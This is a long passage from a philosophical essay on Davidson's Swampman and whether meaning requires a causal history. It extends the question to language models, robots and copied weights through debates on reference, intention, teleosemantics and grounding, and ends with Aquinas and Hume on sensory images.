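Davidson needed an account like this because he also held that the mental supervenes on the physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains this as the view that if physical descriptions cannot distinguish two events, mental descriptions cannot either. Swampman looks like a counterexample, but Davidson replied that he and Swampman do differ physically, because their causal histories differ. Leclerc thinks the comparison with sunburn fails, because a thought is *about* something and a patch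 of skin is not. He argues that if the outside world helps determine what a thought is, the thought cannot simply be an event in the brain. But he agrees with Davidson that past encounters help determine what we think about.

### Origin and history

Davidson returned to the replica in 1990, in the companion essay to *Turing's Test*. His objection to counting it as a thinker was that it had learned nothing, since a thought about stars, squid or sawdust must trace back causally to samples of them. Its accidental creation in the swamp did not count against it, because he held in that essay that a thinker need not have been born.

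"History" here means what has happened to a thinker since it came into existence, not how it came into existence. Swampman's condition is therefore temporary. In a footnote to the 1987 essay, Davidson says that Swampman only needs time to acquire a causal history.

In 1990 Davidson also said in passing that the replica, Swampman, would lack feelings, but the reason he gave applies only to thoughts. Leclerc holds that Swampman is conscious and has sensations. Davidson's argument does not rule out that Swampman would feel pain if it burned its hand on a stove on its first morning.

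### Triangulation

Davidson demands contact with things because of his account of how a thought gets its subject. *Externalisms*, a paper he gave at a conference in 1996, begins with the problem that a word has many causes. When a child sees a cow and says "cow", the causes of the word include the cow, the light from it, the image on the child's retina, the activity of his nerves and, far enough back, the Big Bang. If we say that the word refers to its normal cause, we still have to choose among these.

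Davidson's solution is to add a second person looking at the same cow. The cow is a cause of both people's reactions, but they don't share the light that enters their eyes or the activity in their brains. Their lines of sight meet at the cow. The name "triangulation" comes from the similar way a surveyor fixes the position of a tower by sighting it from two places.

Triangulation is also meant to explain how mistakes are possible. If a man says "cow" in front of both real cows and convincing fakes, we could say that his word covers both and he is never wrong. But if everyone else stays silent in front of a fake, his reaction differs from theirs. Davidson adds that the creatures must be able to notice such differences themselves. Sunflowers all turn towards the sun, but they don't notice one another. Two lionesses cornering a gazelle do better, because each watches the other as well as the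 gazelle.

Davidson thinks such a triangle is necessary but not sufficient for thought. He describes an African bird that leads people to wild bees' nests, corrects them when they stray and then shares the honey. He sees no reason to credit the bird with beliefs. He says that language is what's missing, but admits that this answer isn't very helpful, because language already involves thought. In *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, Ludwig asks whether, if we assume that a solitary creature cannot have contentful thoughts, we can show that a second creature would not help at all.

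Past encounters matter because the first examples give a word its meaning for a learner. If a mother points to fake cows that she believes are real and says "cow", her child's word covers the fakes, so he is not mistaken when he applies it to them. He can doubt whether something is a cow only after he has learned the word.

Swampman has had no such lessons, but on its first afternoon it can stand in a field with a farmer, look at the same cow and notice when he reacts strangely. Davidson also allows that the habits creatures bring to triangulation may be inherited rather than learned. Triangulation is therefore a good argument that a thinker needs contact with things and other people, but a weaker one that the contact must already have happened.

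### Representing what evolution selected

Teleosemantics, the other main theory that makes history essential, appeals to a much longer history. It explains what a state represents by its biological function, and explains that function by natural selection. Usher (2004), a critic of the theory, gives the example of a frog whose visual neurons respond to small, dark, moving dots. According to teleosemantics, the neurons represent flies because the frog's ancestors evolved this response through encounters with flies, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it as a fly.

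*Teleosemantics* explains the theory with monkeys that have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Other monkeys respond by running into the trees, looking up or looking down. These responses determine what each call represents, since a call is true when the response it produces would help the monkeys survive.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan imagined an accidental double of a person in 1984, three years before Davidson's story, and she too denied that it would have beliefs, hopes or fears. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (1996) explains that Davidson worried about what was missing from the double's own life, while she worried more about its lack of evolutionary ancestors. She argues that something that focuses light for no purpose is not an eye, and that an activity with no purpose is not thinking. On her view, if Swampman's brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup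 is as much its function as thinking is. She concludes that Swampman thinks neither truly nor falsely, because nothing determines whether it is using its brain correctly.

Millikan's argument also depends on what she calls real kinds, groups in which there is a good reason why we can learn about some members by studying others. We can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs have copied their genes from common ancestors. Davidson and Swampman form a real kind because their internal structure is the same. You and Davidson belong to another, the human species, but no real kind narrower than physical objects in general includes both you and Swampman. Millikan accepts that if humans salivate, Davidson probably does, and that if Davidson does, so does Swampman. She denies that this gives us a science of humans and Swampman together, since no causal connection runs from humans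 in general to Swampman.

This is a good reason to leave Swampman out of human psychology. But it doesn't show that Swampman has no thoughts unless thinking is itself a biological kind, as frogs are, and a critic will deny that it is.

Millikan's argument against relying on dispositions is stronger. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that Swampman means water by "water", because water is what would cause it to use the word in situations close to its actual one. Millikan asks which situations count. Suppose Davidson's wife has a lookalike in Australia. Swampman would call her "my wife" if they met, so Fodor has to explain why the phrase refers only to the woman in Berkeley. Swampman would also fail to recognise the right woman in a good enough disguise. Millikan argues that counting only normal conditions doesn't help, because what is normal for someone's concept depends on how that person acquired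 and trained it, and Swampman has never been in any conditions at all.

She admits that she is partly shifting the burden of proof onto her opponents. They might answer that a glass is fragile even though nobody can list every condition in which it would break. This answer helps with rough classifications, such as what counts as a drink, but not much with the two women, because if the women look and behave alike, Swampman's dispositions fit both equally well.

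### Papineau's answer

David Papineau, another defender of teleosemantics, used to say that a powerful theory may overrule our intuitions about Swampman. *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (Papineau, 2001) describes how a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, unsettled him by asking whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople for meat. Papineau first replied that they might be conscious even without beliefs, which would be a reason not to kill them. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people accept killing cows, which are also conscious. Human beings are protected because they make plans and form relationships, and on Papineau's theory Swamppeople could do neither.

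Papineau now compares his theory to the discovery that water is H₂O. Ordinary people identify water by its role, as the colourless, tasteless liquid that we can drink, and chemists discovered what fills that role. Water would still be H₂O even if another substance, XYZ, might have filled the role instead, and even if someone dying of thirst would gladly drink XYZ. Similarly, Papineau holds that states with a history of selection fill the role of beliefs in actual creatures. In a world with Swamppeople, different states would fill it, and we would be right to care about them.

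This answer rescues the theory by making it more modest. Papineau's main claim is now about which states play the part of beliefs in the actual world, and he treats whether to *call* Swampman's states beliefs as a question about how we use words. He also accepts that his theory would be false if there were plenty of actual Swamppeople. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that defenders cannot dismiss the objection by calling Swampman fictitious, and offers a similar argument that uses only real organisms.

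Some sympathisers drop the history requirement altogether. The online post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* argues that Swampman's thoughts have meaning because they still make sense as attempts to match the world, just as a grandmaster's moves make sense as attempts to win.

### What an observer would make of Swampman

The easiest way to predict what Swampman will do when a friend knocks at the door is to assume that it believes a friend is there and wants to be polite. This works as well as it did with Davidson, from the first minute. Leclerc asks how we are to explain what Swampman does as it comes out of the swamp, since we could hardly appeal to beliefs that it only seems to have.

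Leclerc doubts that Swampman could produce new sentences, because using old words in a new situation requires comparing that situation with earlier ones. But in the story, Swampman's brain does whatever Davidson's would have done. It would therefore compare the new situation with earlier ones that it only seems to remember, and Swampman would produce new sentences as Davidson would have.

A defender of Davidson could say that the predictions work because Swampman's brain happens to match that of someone who did have those beliefs. But a stranger who had never heard of Davidson would predict Swampman's behaviour equally well, which is fairly good evidence that Swampman has beliefs of some kind. The predictions are poor evidence about which beliefs he has, because they would be the same whether we credited the twins with thoughts about H₂O or about XYZ.

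Davidson's theory of interpretation, which underlies his example of the traveller without a dictionary, raises another problem for him. The traveller assumes that most of a speaker's beliefs are true and matches the sentences she accepts with her circumstances. *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* reports an objection from Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig. An interpreter who works this way needs to know the speaker's present surroundings and her dispositions to respond to them, but not how she learned her words, so the interpreter should be able to understand Swampman. If Davidson adds that the speaker must have the right past, he can no longer treat the interpreter's standpoint as basic. Lepore and Ludwig would give up Swampman and keep the theory of interpretation. *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning* argues that the problem is worse than they realised,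 because the thought experiment sets two incompatible accounts of meaning in Davidson's work against each other.

Davidson's partial defence is that interpretation takes time. By the time an interpreter has matched a few hundred of Swampman's sentences with their circumstances, Swampman will have spent days among houses, cows and people, and so acquired some history. But the interpreter will naturally use what she has learned to interpret its earliest remarks too. If "house" meant house on Friday, and Swampman had used the word in exactly the same way the previous Monday, it is hard to see why the word meant nothing on Monday.

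Nobody has said how much history Swampman would need before it could think. Davidson allows that a child can often learn a word after hearing it once, but he holds that nothing can have just one belief, so a single encounter with a house could not give Swampman its first thought. He accepts that thoughtfulness comes in degrees, so the lack of a sharp boundary is not itself a serious problem.

It is harder to say what Swampman's encounters with houses would contribute. A child becomes disposed to use the word "house" by encountering houses, but Swampman was already disposed to use it before seeing one. To return to Davidson's sunburn comparison, an hour in the sun does not turn an old lamp burn into sunburn. By the same reasoning, Swampman's original words might remain meaningless even if it acquired meaningful new ones. Davidson could reply that seeing houses gives Swampman new beliefs about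 them and helps maintain its use of the word. This is plausible, but it means that a word can become meaningful without having been learned through encounters with things. On Millikan's theory, waiting would not solve the problem, since Swampman would still have no evolutionary ancestors.

### Whether the example deserves an answer

In *Get Real*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) refuses to take Swampman seriously. He complains that such stories imitate experiments by removing one factor, in this case the past, and keeping everything else the same, but that they measure only our intuitions. He asks us to imagine that a cow gives birth to something that matches a shark atom for atom. A biologist asked whether it was a shark would assume the question was a joke. Similarly, if physicists found something that attracted iron but lacked the internal structure of a magnet, they would have more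 urgent questions than whether to call it a magnet. Dennett does not believe that thinking has an essence that such cases could reveal.

He is right that Swampman is too improbable to cause practical difficulty. But he also says that if scientists found exceptions to a regularity, they would revise their science and then adjust their use of words to fit. So his dismissal of the case is reasonable only as long as thoughtful behaviour comes with the usual sort of past.

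*Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* goes further and questions whether the story is coherent. Swampman appears in a different part of the swamp from where Davidson died, so its sense of where it is would be wrong from the start, and the paper suggests that Swampman might be insane. This seems exaggerated, since people who faint and wake up somewhere else are usually confused only for a while.

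Davidson came to rely on the example less, and the same paper remarks that he seems to have grown tired of it. Even in 1987 he said that his argument needed no science fiction, and *Externalisms* makes the case with cows, lionesses and children. But he kept the requirement itself. Leclerc quotes a late statement in which Davidson puts "a history of encounters with some of the things we speak about" at the heart of his view.

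### Which concepts need a past

The argument for history is strongest for memories and for thoughts about particular people and things. Remembering a wedding requires having been there. If two women look and behave alike, nothing in Swampman's head or dispositions connects its first thought of "my wife" with one rather than the other. If the thought is about either woman, something outside Swampman must determine which. A past with one of them would do this, and meeting one of them might too, but that meeting would begin a history with her.

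Words for natural kinds, such as "water" and "dog", may apply only to things of the same kind as the samples from which a speaker or her community learned them. If so, Swampman's word "water" applies to nothing, because Swampman has no such samples. Swampman might still be able to think about liquids that look and taste like water. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses a similar suggestion by the philosopher Joe Levine, that Swampman could think of a "watery substance" even if it could not think of water, but rejects his argument for it. If Levine is right, Swampman can think about more than Davidson supposed.

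Davidson's example, "house", was not a good choice. A house is a building for people to live in, whatever it looks like and whoever built it, so "house" is more like Kuczynski's "leg" than like "water".

The case for requiring a causal history is weakest for number and logic. We can imagine twins who learned "water" from different liquids, but if one twin learned "seven" by counting apples and the other by counting pebbles, they still learned the same number. Triangulation doesn't help much here either. Davidson complains that Saul Kripke's discussion of following a rule relies almost entirely on mathematical examples, which leave out the object that teacher and learner can both see. The criticism is fair, but Davidson's own account relies on a visible cause that two people share, so it does not explain what fixes the meaning of "seven".

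Davidson could still insist that nobody can think about numbers without also having thoughts about ordinary things. On Millikan's theory, Swampman could not think about arithmetic or anything else, because nothing determines whether it is using its brain correctly. But if Swampman wrote out a new proof on its first afternoon, answered a mathematician's questions about every step, and found and corrected its own mistake, it would be hard to say what earlier dealings with apples or pebbles would have added to its understanding of the proof.

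## Whether a machine can inherit or acquire the history that meaning needs

Unlike Swampman, a language model has a past. Developers trained it on what people wrote about dogs they had kept, apples they had counted and times they had burned their hands. Its words might therefore inherit a suitable history from those writers, much as a student who says "Plato" inherits the name from her teachers. The training might also count as the model's own history.

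### The octopus test

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment about whether a system can learn meaning from text alone. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages in English through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the coconuts and trees that the castaways write about, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus cannot learn what the messages mean, and that neither can a system trained only on text. Rhee (2026) explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that they use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks or sounds, and "meaning" for a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

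Bender and Koller also thought that the octopus would be exposed if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version of the story the castaways may never notice the switch. This weakens the support for the claim about meaning but does not refute it. Useless advice about coconuts would have been evidence that the octopus did not know what coconuts were. If its advice is good for years, the main reason left for saying that it means nothing by "coconut" is that it has never encountered one.

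Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a question to an answer. For a person in situation h, P_human(h) is the set of statements that an ideally well-informed human could draw from reliable writings. P_AI(h) is the set of statements that a human reader would take from the model's output. The output is sound if

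P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

and a hallucination is a statement that belongs to P_AI(h) but not to P_human(h). The human also has a direct connection to the world through experience, which the model lacks. Floridi and his co-authors conclude that the model exploits content that people have already grounded.

The mathematics clearly defines when a model's answer is as good as a well-read person's. It doesn't show that the model lacks a connection to the world, because that is one of its assumptions. People also rely heavily on content that others have grounded. A historian has no experience of Julius Caesar and depends on writers who depended on other writers, yet her sentences are about Caesar.

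### Chains of speakers

The philosopher Saul Kripke explained how a speaker can use a name to refer to something she knows almost nothing about. Somebody gives a person or thing a name, other people pick it up from them, and it passes from speaker to speaker. When a later speaker uses the name, she refers to the person or thing originally named.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with a student called Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke reads a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, and he texts the news to a friend. In fact Kurt Gödel proved it, so Luke's only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel and not Peano. Yet we would say that Luke has told his friend something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, because the chain connects his word to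 Peano. If ants crawling in the sand happened to trace the same sentence, they would have said nothing about anyone.

Deference to experts can play a similar role. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet he meant elms when he said "elm". The philosopher Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts. He imagined a patient who has had arthritis for years and tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts the correction. The correction makes sense only if he was already thinking about arthritis and was wrong about it. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and personal past, in a community where "arthritis" also covers pains like the one in his thigh. There he would have been right, and he would have been thinking about a different ailment.

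Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to a language model that trains on the sentence Luke read and then produces it. A sceptic says that the model receives only strings of symbols, which do not by themselves determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings have histories, which can fix their reference even for a user who, like Luke with "Peano", doesn't know them. On their view, whether the model refers to Peano depends on whether it belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to him. They think that a model's ordinary-looking conversation is some evidence that it does belong, but they do not claim to have proved it.

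A follower of Davidson can object that Luke borrows one name after learning thousands of other words, many of them in front of the things they apply to, whereas a text-only model has borrowed every word. An example from Mandelkern and Linzen partly answers this objection. Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with anyone is through a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He eventually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the false sentence about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to agree that Izzy refers to Peano, although he too has borrowed all his words. The example is good evidence that isolation from things does not prevent reference. But Izzy has a human brain and presumably wants to get out, so we may judge that he refers to Peano because we think he has a mind.

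### The dispute over intentions

Kripke added to his account the condition that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If he liked the sound of "Napoleon" and gave the name to his pet aardvark, he would not be using it to refer to the emperor.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a sentence has a literal meaning only if whoever produced it had suitable intentions, and that language models have none. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally think she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect us to judge that what she said was false, because she meant the animal. They argue that even a word with only one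 meaning in English needs a speaker who intends to use it as English speakers do, because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages. On their account, the intention can consist in the way Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", and need not be a conscious thought.

Sita's case shows that intentions can decide between the meanings that a language allows. The further claim that nothing has a meaning without an intention is harder to accept. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe a case in which Sita overhears the sentence and repeats that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. They agree that her report gets its meaning from the speaker. They can still insist that she must intend to pass on what he said, but she does not need to have either kind of bat in mind.

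Their argument that models lack suitable intentions relies partly on the mistaken claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket, and so cannot distinguish the meanings. Only the starting vector is the same. As Millière and Buckner explain, each layer of the network then adjusts the vector according to the surrounding words, so by the later layers "bat" has different vectors in sentences about caves and about cricket. Rhee observes that models can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas.

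Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and whose texts have the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights as a model trained on English. They conclude that models respond only to statistics and not to meaning. But someone who accepts Twin Earth can reply that the two models could still differ in meaning, as Putnam's twins do, because they learned their words from different sources.

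Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that referring to something may require only a very slight intention. A small child can refer to things without any idea of what reference or a speech community is, so an implicit tendency to use words as others do may be enough. They leave open whether models have even this tendency, and warn against demanding more of a model than of a child.

Other philosophers try to do without the model's intentions. Millière and Buckner summarise several of these proposals:

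- Koch argues that the model's design can take the place of an intention. Developers build models to reproduce the patterns in their training text, and this keeps later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, which is what Kripke's condition was for.
- Pepp drops the condition altogether. She points to children and to people who say a name involuntarily, and argues that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a reference.
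- Borg holds that a model's sentences have their standard meaning through deference to the community, although the model lacks the kind of intentionality that agency and conscious understanding require.
- Lederman and Mahowald, whose paper supplied the earlier comparison with photocopies, argue that the outputs derive their meaning from human texts.

Kripke's aardvark is a useful test of these proposals. If a user tells a current model that she has named her aardvark Napoleon and asks what Napoleon should eat, it will recommend ants and termites. "Napoleon" refers to an emperor in most of the training text, so the model is doing more than repeating the usual pattern. It follows the user's new use of the name and can return to the old one if she asks about Waterloo. Whether or not we call this an intention, it plays much of the role Kripke gave to intention, which is to keep a speaker's use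 of a name tied to the use she learned it from.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the user supplies the meaning. On their view, people treat a model's output as if a competent speaker had written it and choose the interpretation that makes it most useful. They call the result "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can gain knowledge this way. This explains why meaningless sentences could be useful to a reader, but not why the model produces sentences that work so well on one consistent interpretation. To explain that, we have to look at how the model learned from meaningful text.

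### Names that a model invents

Inheritance cannot explain a name that nobody has used before. Lederman and Mahowald noticed that models can name things they have made, such as parts of a picture built from keyboard characters. Suppose a model draws a castle this way and calls its left tower "Fenwick". The user asks for a door beside Fenwick, and the model puts one next to the left tower. No chain of earlier speakers connects "Fenwick" with that tower.

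Lederman and Mahowald respond with a version of interpretationism, the view that something has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour. On this view, if the best explanation of where the door went is that the model intended "Fenwick" to name the left tower, then the model had that intention. Pepp suggests something more basic, an ability to have a particular object in mind without relying on language or on full beliefs and intentions.

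With the castle, the model also meets much of Davidson's demand for contact. The tower consists of characters that the model produced and can process directly, and the user can see them too. If she says "No, the other tower", the model can correct itself. This is close to Davidson's triangle of two speakers and a shared object. It doesn't follow that the model can refer to stone towers, which it has never encountered in this way.

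### Meaning as a role in reasoning

Piantadosi and Hill would say it is a mistake to look for meaning in chains and intentions. If a concept's meaning is its role in reasoning, a model might learn that role from text, because people record their reasoning when they write. The word "and" is the simplest example. From "A" and "B" we may infer "A and B", and from "A and B" we may infer either part. On this theory, a thinker disposed to reason this way means *and* by the word, whatever its past.

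Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an AND gate, an electronic component that gives a high voltage only if both its inputs are high, has the same pattern. Nobody thinks that the gate means *and*, so the pattern is not enough unless the items in it already express statements. A supporter of the theory can reply that the gate has only this one pattern, whereas a model connects "and" with "or", "not", "everyone" and thousands of other words. The reply helps, but it assumes that a large enough structure has only one reasonable interpretation. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny this, because many different networks of ideas could each be coherent, and something outside the network has to connect one of them with our world. For the same reason, they do not think that a model's colour words have meaning just because the model arranges them internally in a way that resembles the arrangement of the colours.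 They allow that logical words may be an exception, since the meaning of "and" may be nothing more than its role.

Millière and Buckner add that the philosopher Ned Block, who developed the theory, counted a concept's connections with the senses and with action as part of its role. A text-only model has nothing that obviously corresponds to these connections. They also ask whether a model that has learned which sentences tend to go together is drawing inferences or only imitating them.

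The theory is most convincing for the concepts that gave Davidson the most trouble, such as logic and number, and least convincing for "water". The twins on Earth and Twin Earth reason with the word in the same way, so its role in their reasoning does not determine which liquid either of them is thinking about. A model trained on chemistry and cookery books may grasp very well how people reason about water and still depend on the books' writers for its connection with H₂O.

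### Post-training as a history

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can give a model's internal states meaning of their own. On their account, an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and if evolution, learning or training kept the state because carrying that information was useful. The second condition comes from the selection-based theories that explain why a frog's neurons represent flies. It allows for mistakes, because a state whose function is to carry information can perform that function badly.

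Coelho Mollo and Millière think that models meet the first condition through testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have said and written. A model's training text was likewise shaped by its writers' dealings with the world. In their 2026 summary of the argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that a text-only model depends entirely on such intermediaries, which no animal does.

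Text prediction alone does not obviously meet the second condition, since it rewards a model for predicting the next word whether or not the resulting statement is true. But in one common method of post-training, people rank several answers to the same question by standards that include truthfulness. Developers train a second network to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly. Suppose some internal state carries the information that butter is bad for burns, and so helps the model give good first-aid advice. If training strengthens the state for that reason, the state acquires the function of carrying that information. If the state later leads the model to recommend butter, it has misrepresented a fact about burns.

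More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that prediction can be enough in a narrow field. Researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and could then read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a piece had changed colour, the network chose moves that were legal in the altered position, which is good evidence that it used information about the board. Later work suggests that it relies on many separate rules of thumb rather than one consistent picture of the game. Othello is also an unusually favourable case, because a list of moves completely determines the position, whereas no list of sentences determines everything about dogs.

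Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that post-training relies on the raters' connection with the world and doesn't give the model one of its own. A frog that snaps at the wrong things goes hungry, whereas a model that says something false about burns gets a low mark from a person who compares the sentence with what she believes. Only the mark reaches the model, so the model learns to satisfy people who are in touch with the world.

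This objection has some force. If every rater believed that butter was good for burns, training would strengthen whatever states led the model to say so. It would then be unclear whether the function of those states was to track burns or raters' beliefs about burns. Children also learn a great deal from adults who may be wrong, but a child who touches the stove can discover the adults' mistake. A model has no such check unless its training includes one.

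Cojocariu also imagines settlers who bring to Mars a model trained on Earth. The settlers soon use "outside" for a place that would kill them, while the model still suggests stepping outside for some fresh air. Its associations stay the same until someone trains it on text the settlers wrote. He concludes that its states follow text about a world and not the world itself.

The model is certainly out of date, but that doesn't make its words meaningless. Under a selection-based theory, it would be misrepresenting Mars, as the frog misrepresents a pellet. Cojocariu's better point is that a fly controls the frog's neurons while it is present, so they stop firing when the fly leaves. A text-only model has no such connection with anything it describes, so it cannot detect flies. But thinking about something doesn't require detecting it, since people can think about Julius Caesar without being able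 to detect him.

A different worry is that the account makes content too easy to come by. Replying to Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary, a reader named Wojciech Kryszak pointed out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that such a device has some very simple content, because they do not claim that content amounts to understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what their argument then achieves. It would at least show that a model can be right or wrong about burns without a human interpreter. That is roughly the position of the earlier patient when she repeats "pancreatitis", and good reasoning about burns would have to be shown separately.

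### Learning from causal interaction

Davidson requires an artefact to learn from causal interactions, which involves more than receiving useful information. An interaction normally goes both ways. Things affect the learner, the learner acts on them, and the result changes what it does next. How well a machine meets this requirement depends on both the machine and the word.

Dogs have affected a text-only model only through what people wrote about them, and the model has never done anything to a dog. Davidson would presumably say that it doesn't mean dog by "dog". But it has dealt with many sentences, questions and rhymes, which are also things in the world, so by his standard it has a much better claim to mean sentence by "sentence". Stoljar and Zhang, whom Millière and Buckner cite, reach a similar position by a different argument. They argue that language models cannot think about bananas,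 which leaves open that the models think about the word "bananas".

A *multimodal model* has a shorter causal chain to dogs. Light from a dog formed the photograph, so the dog's shape reached the model without anyone describing it. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such a model might represent only patterns of pixels if its training didn't favour representing anything more. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its data would be far richer than text, but it would still have learned entirely from other people's interactions with the world. It would never have stroked a dog or pulled its tail and learned from the result.

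An *agent* that learns by succeeding or failing at tasks does act. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that systems should learn mainly from long periods of acting and observing the results, because learning from human data will take them only so far. Silver and Sutton wanted rewards to depend on what happens after an action, not on a person's judgment of it in advance. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only predict whether the cake will be good, but someone who bakes and eats it can report whether it was. Silver and Sutton were writing about ability, not meaning, but their proposal partly answers Cojocariu's objection. If a system learns from how its cakes turned out, its mistakes about baking have consequences that do not depend on what a rater already believed.

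Many agents work on software: they write a program, run it, see it fail and try again. An agent trained this way has learned about bugs by dealing with them. It may have no more contact with dogs than a text-only model, so a history with one kind of thing does not provide a history with another. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the language model or to the whole system, including its tools and stored notes. The same question applies to the history. If an agent notes what went wrong and consults the note later, but its weights stay the same, only the larger system has learned something.

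A robot can come closest to what Davidson had in mind, but a body is not enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that using a language model to turn spoken requests into commands for a robot's separate controller doesn't connect the model's words to anything new. They contrast this with newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose developers train them on images, language, and the robot's own bodily states and movements together. Training preserves some of the internal states because they help the robot act successfully. If a robot has dropped cups, changed its grip and accepted a person's correction when it mistook a bowl for a cup, it has learned from cups in much the way Davidson requires. If it learned only from recordings of other robots, it is closer to the network trained on recordings of people.

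Cojocariu thinks that grounding comes from meeting things one after another, from a particular place, with something at stake. He thinks training on large batches of data in parallel cannot replace this, so adding a camera or more data would not satisfy him. The point about stakes connects with older arguments about bodies and feelings, but it is less clear why the order matters. A robot that learns overnight from a thousand cups it handled during the day has still learned from those cups.

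A machine's own history may also make its meanings differ from ours. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a system trained by unusual rewards may form categories that match no human concept. For example, a robot might be rewarded only for gripping things without breaking them. The state that leads it to say "cup" might then respond to anything thin-walled with a handle, including small jugs. Like the man who learned "dog" from cogs, the robot could use the word as we do for years and still mean something slightly different. Deference would reduce this risk if the robot changed its use of the word when people corrected it.

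### Copied models

Developers routinely copy a model's weights and run the copies on many computers. Suppose engineers copy the weights of a robot that has spent a year learning about cups into a second robot of the same design. The second robot says "I'll fetch a cup" before it has encountered one. It fails Davidson's requirement, taken literally, that the machine itself must have learned, because it has learned nothing.

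The second robot differs from Swampman, though, because engineers copied it from the first, whereas Swampman matched Davidson by accident. If the first robot had learned from bowls instead, the second would be different. If a thought depends on its causes as sunburn does, there is a good case that the second robot means cup, because cups are among the causes of its use of the word. Selection-based theories give the same result, since under them a young frog's neurons have the function of detecting flies before the frog has caught one.

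The literal demand is also odd. If the engineers had moved the weights to a new body and scrapped the old one, most people would say that the robot had a new body and still knew what a cup was. It is hard to see why its word "cup" should lose its meaning just because the old robot is still running. A history that gives a general word its meaning can therefore probably pass to a copy.

A copied memory, however, can be false of the robot that receives it. If the first robot broke a blue cup on Tuesday, the second may say "I broke a blue cup on Tuesday." It can refer to that cup through the copied record, as Luke can refer to Peano through an article, but its statement is false because the second robot wasn't there. The two robots also have separate pasts from this morning on. If they go to different homes, each will mean a different room by "the kitchen".

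Most conversations with a language model run on copies of the same weights and usually leave those weights unchanged. If a user tells one copy about her dog, the model can use that information while it remains in the conversation or in stored notes. The conversation becomes part of the history that the copies share only if developers later train on it.

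## Whether thinking requires senses and a body

A robot that has learned about cups by handling them has senses and a body as well as a history. If only the history matters, a thinker would not need senses, provided that something else, such as other people's words, connected it with cups. Many philosophers and psychologists reject this. Some hold that concepts consist of sensory material, and others that thinking is something a living body does. If either group is right, a system that has only text does not understand "cup", whatever its history.

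### Ideas as copies of experience

In the thirteenth century, the theologian Thomas Aquinas argued that people cannot understand anything without forming sensory images, which he called phantasms. He gave his reasons in *Whether the intellect can actually understand through the intelligible species*, an article in his *Summa Theologiae*. He observed that an injury can leave a man unable to understand even what he already knew. Aquinas believed that the intellect uses no bodily organ, so he inferred that the injury must have damaged the imagination or memory, which the intellect relies on. He also pointed out that we picture examples when we try to understand something, which is why teachers offer them.

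The argument from injury depends on Aquinas's view that the intellect has no bodily organ. If thinking takes place in the brain, an injury can stop it directly, whether or not thinking needs images. We do picture examples when we try to understand something, but this shows only that images help. Aquinas also did not think that every thinker needs images. He exempted angels because he thought their intellects were suited to knowing bodiless things, while ours were suited to knowing things like stones and horses, which we meet through the senses.

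In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, which opens his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume divides the contents of the mind into impressions, which include sensations, passions and emotions, and ideas, the fainter copies we use in thinking. He held that a complex idea need not as a whole copy an impression, since he could imagine a city with golden pavements and ruby walls though he had never seen one. But he held that its simple parts, such as the colour of gold, must copy earlier impressions.

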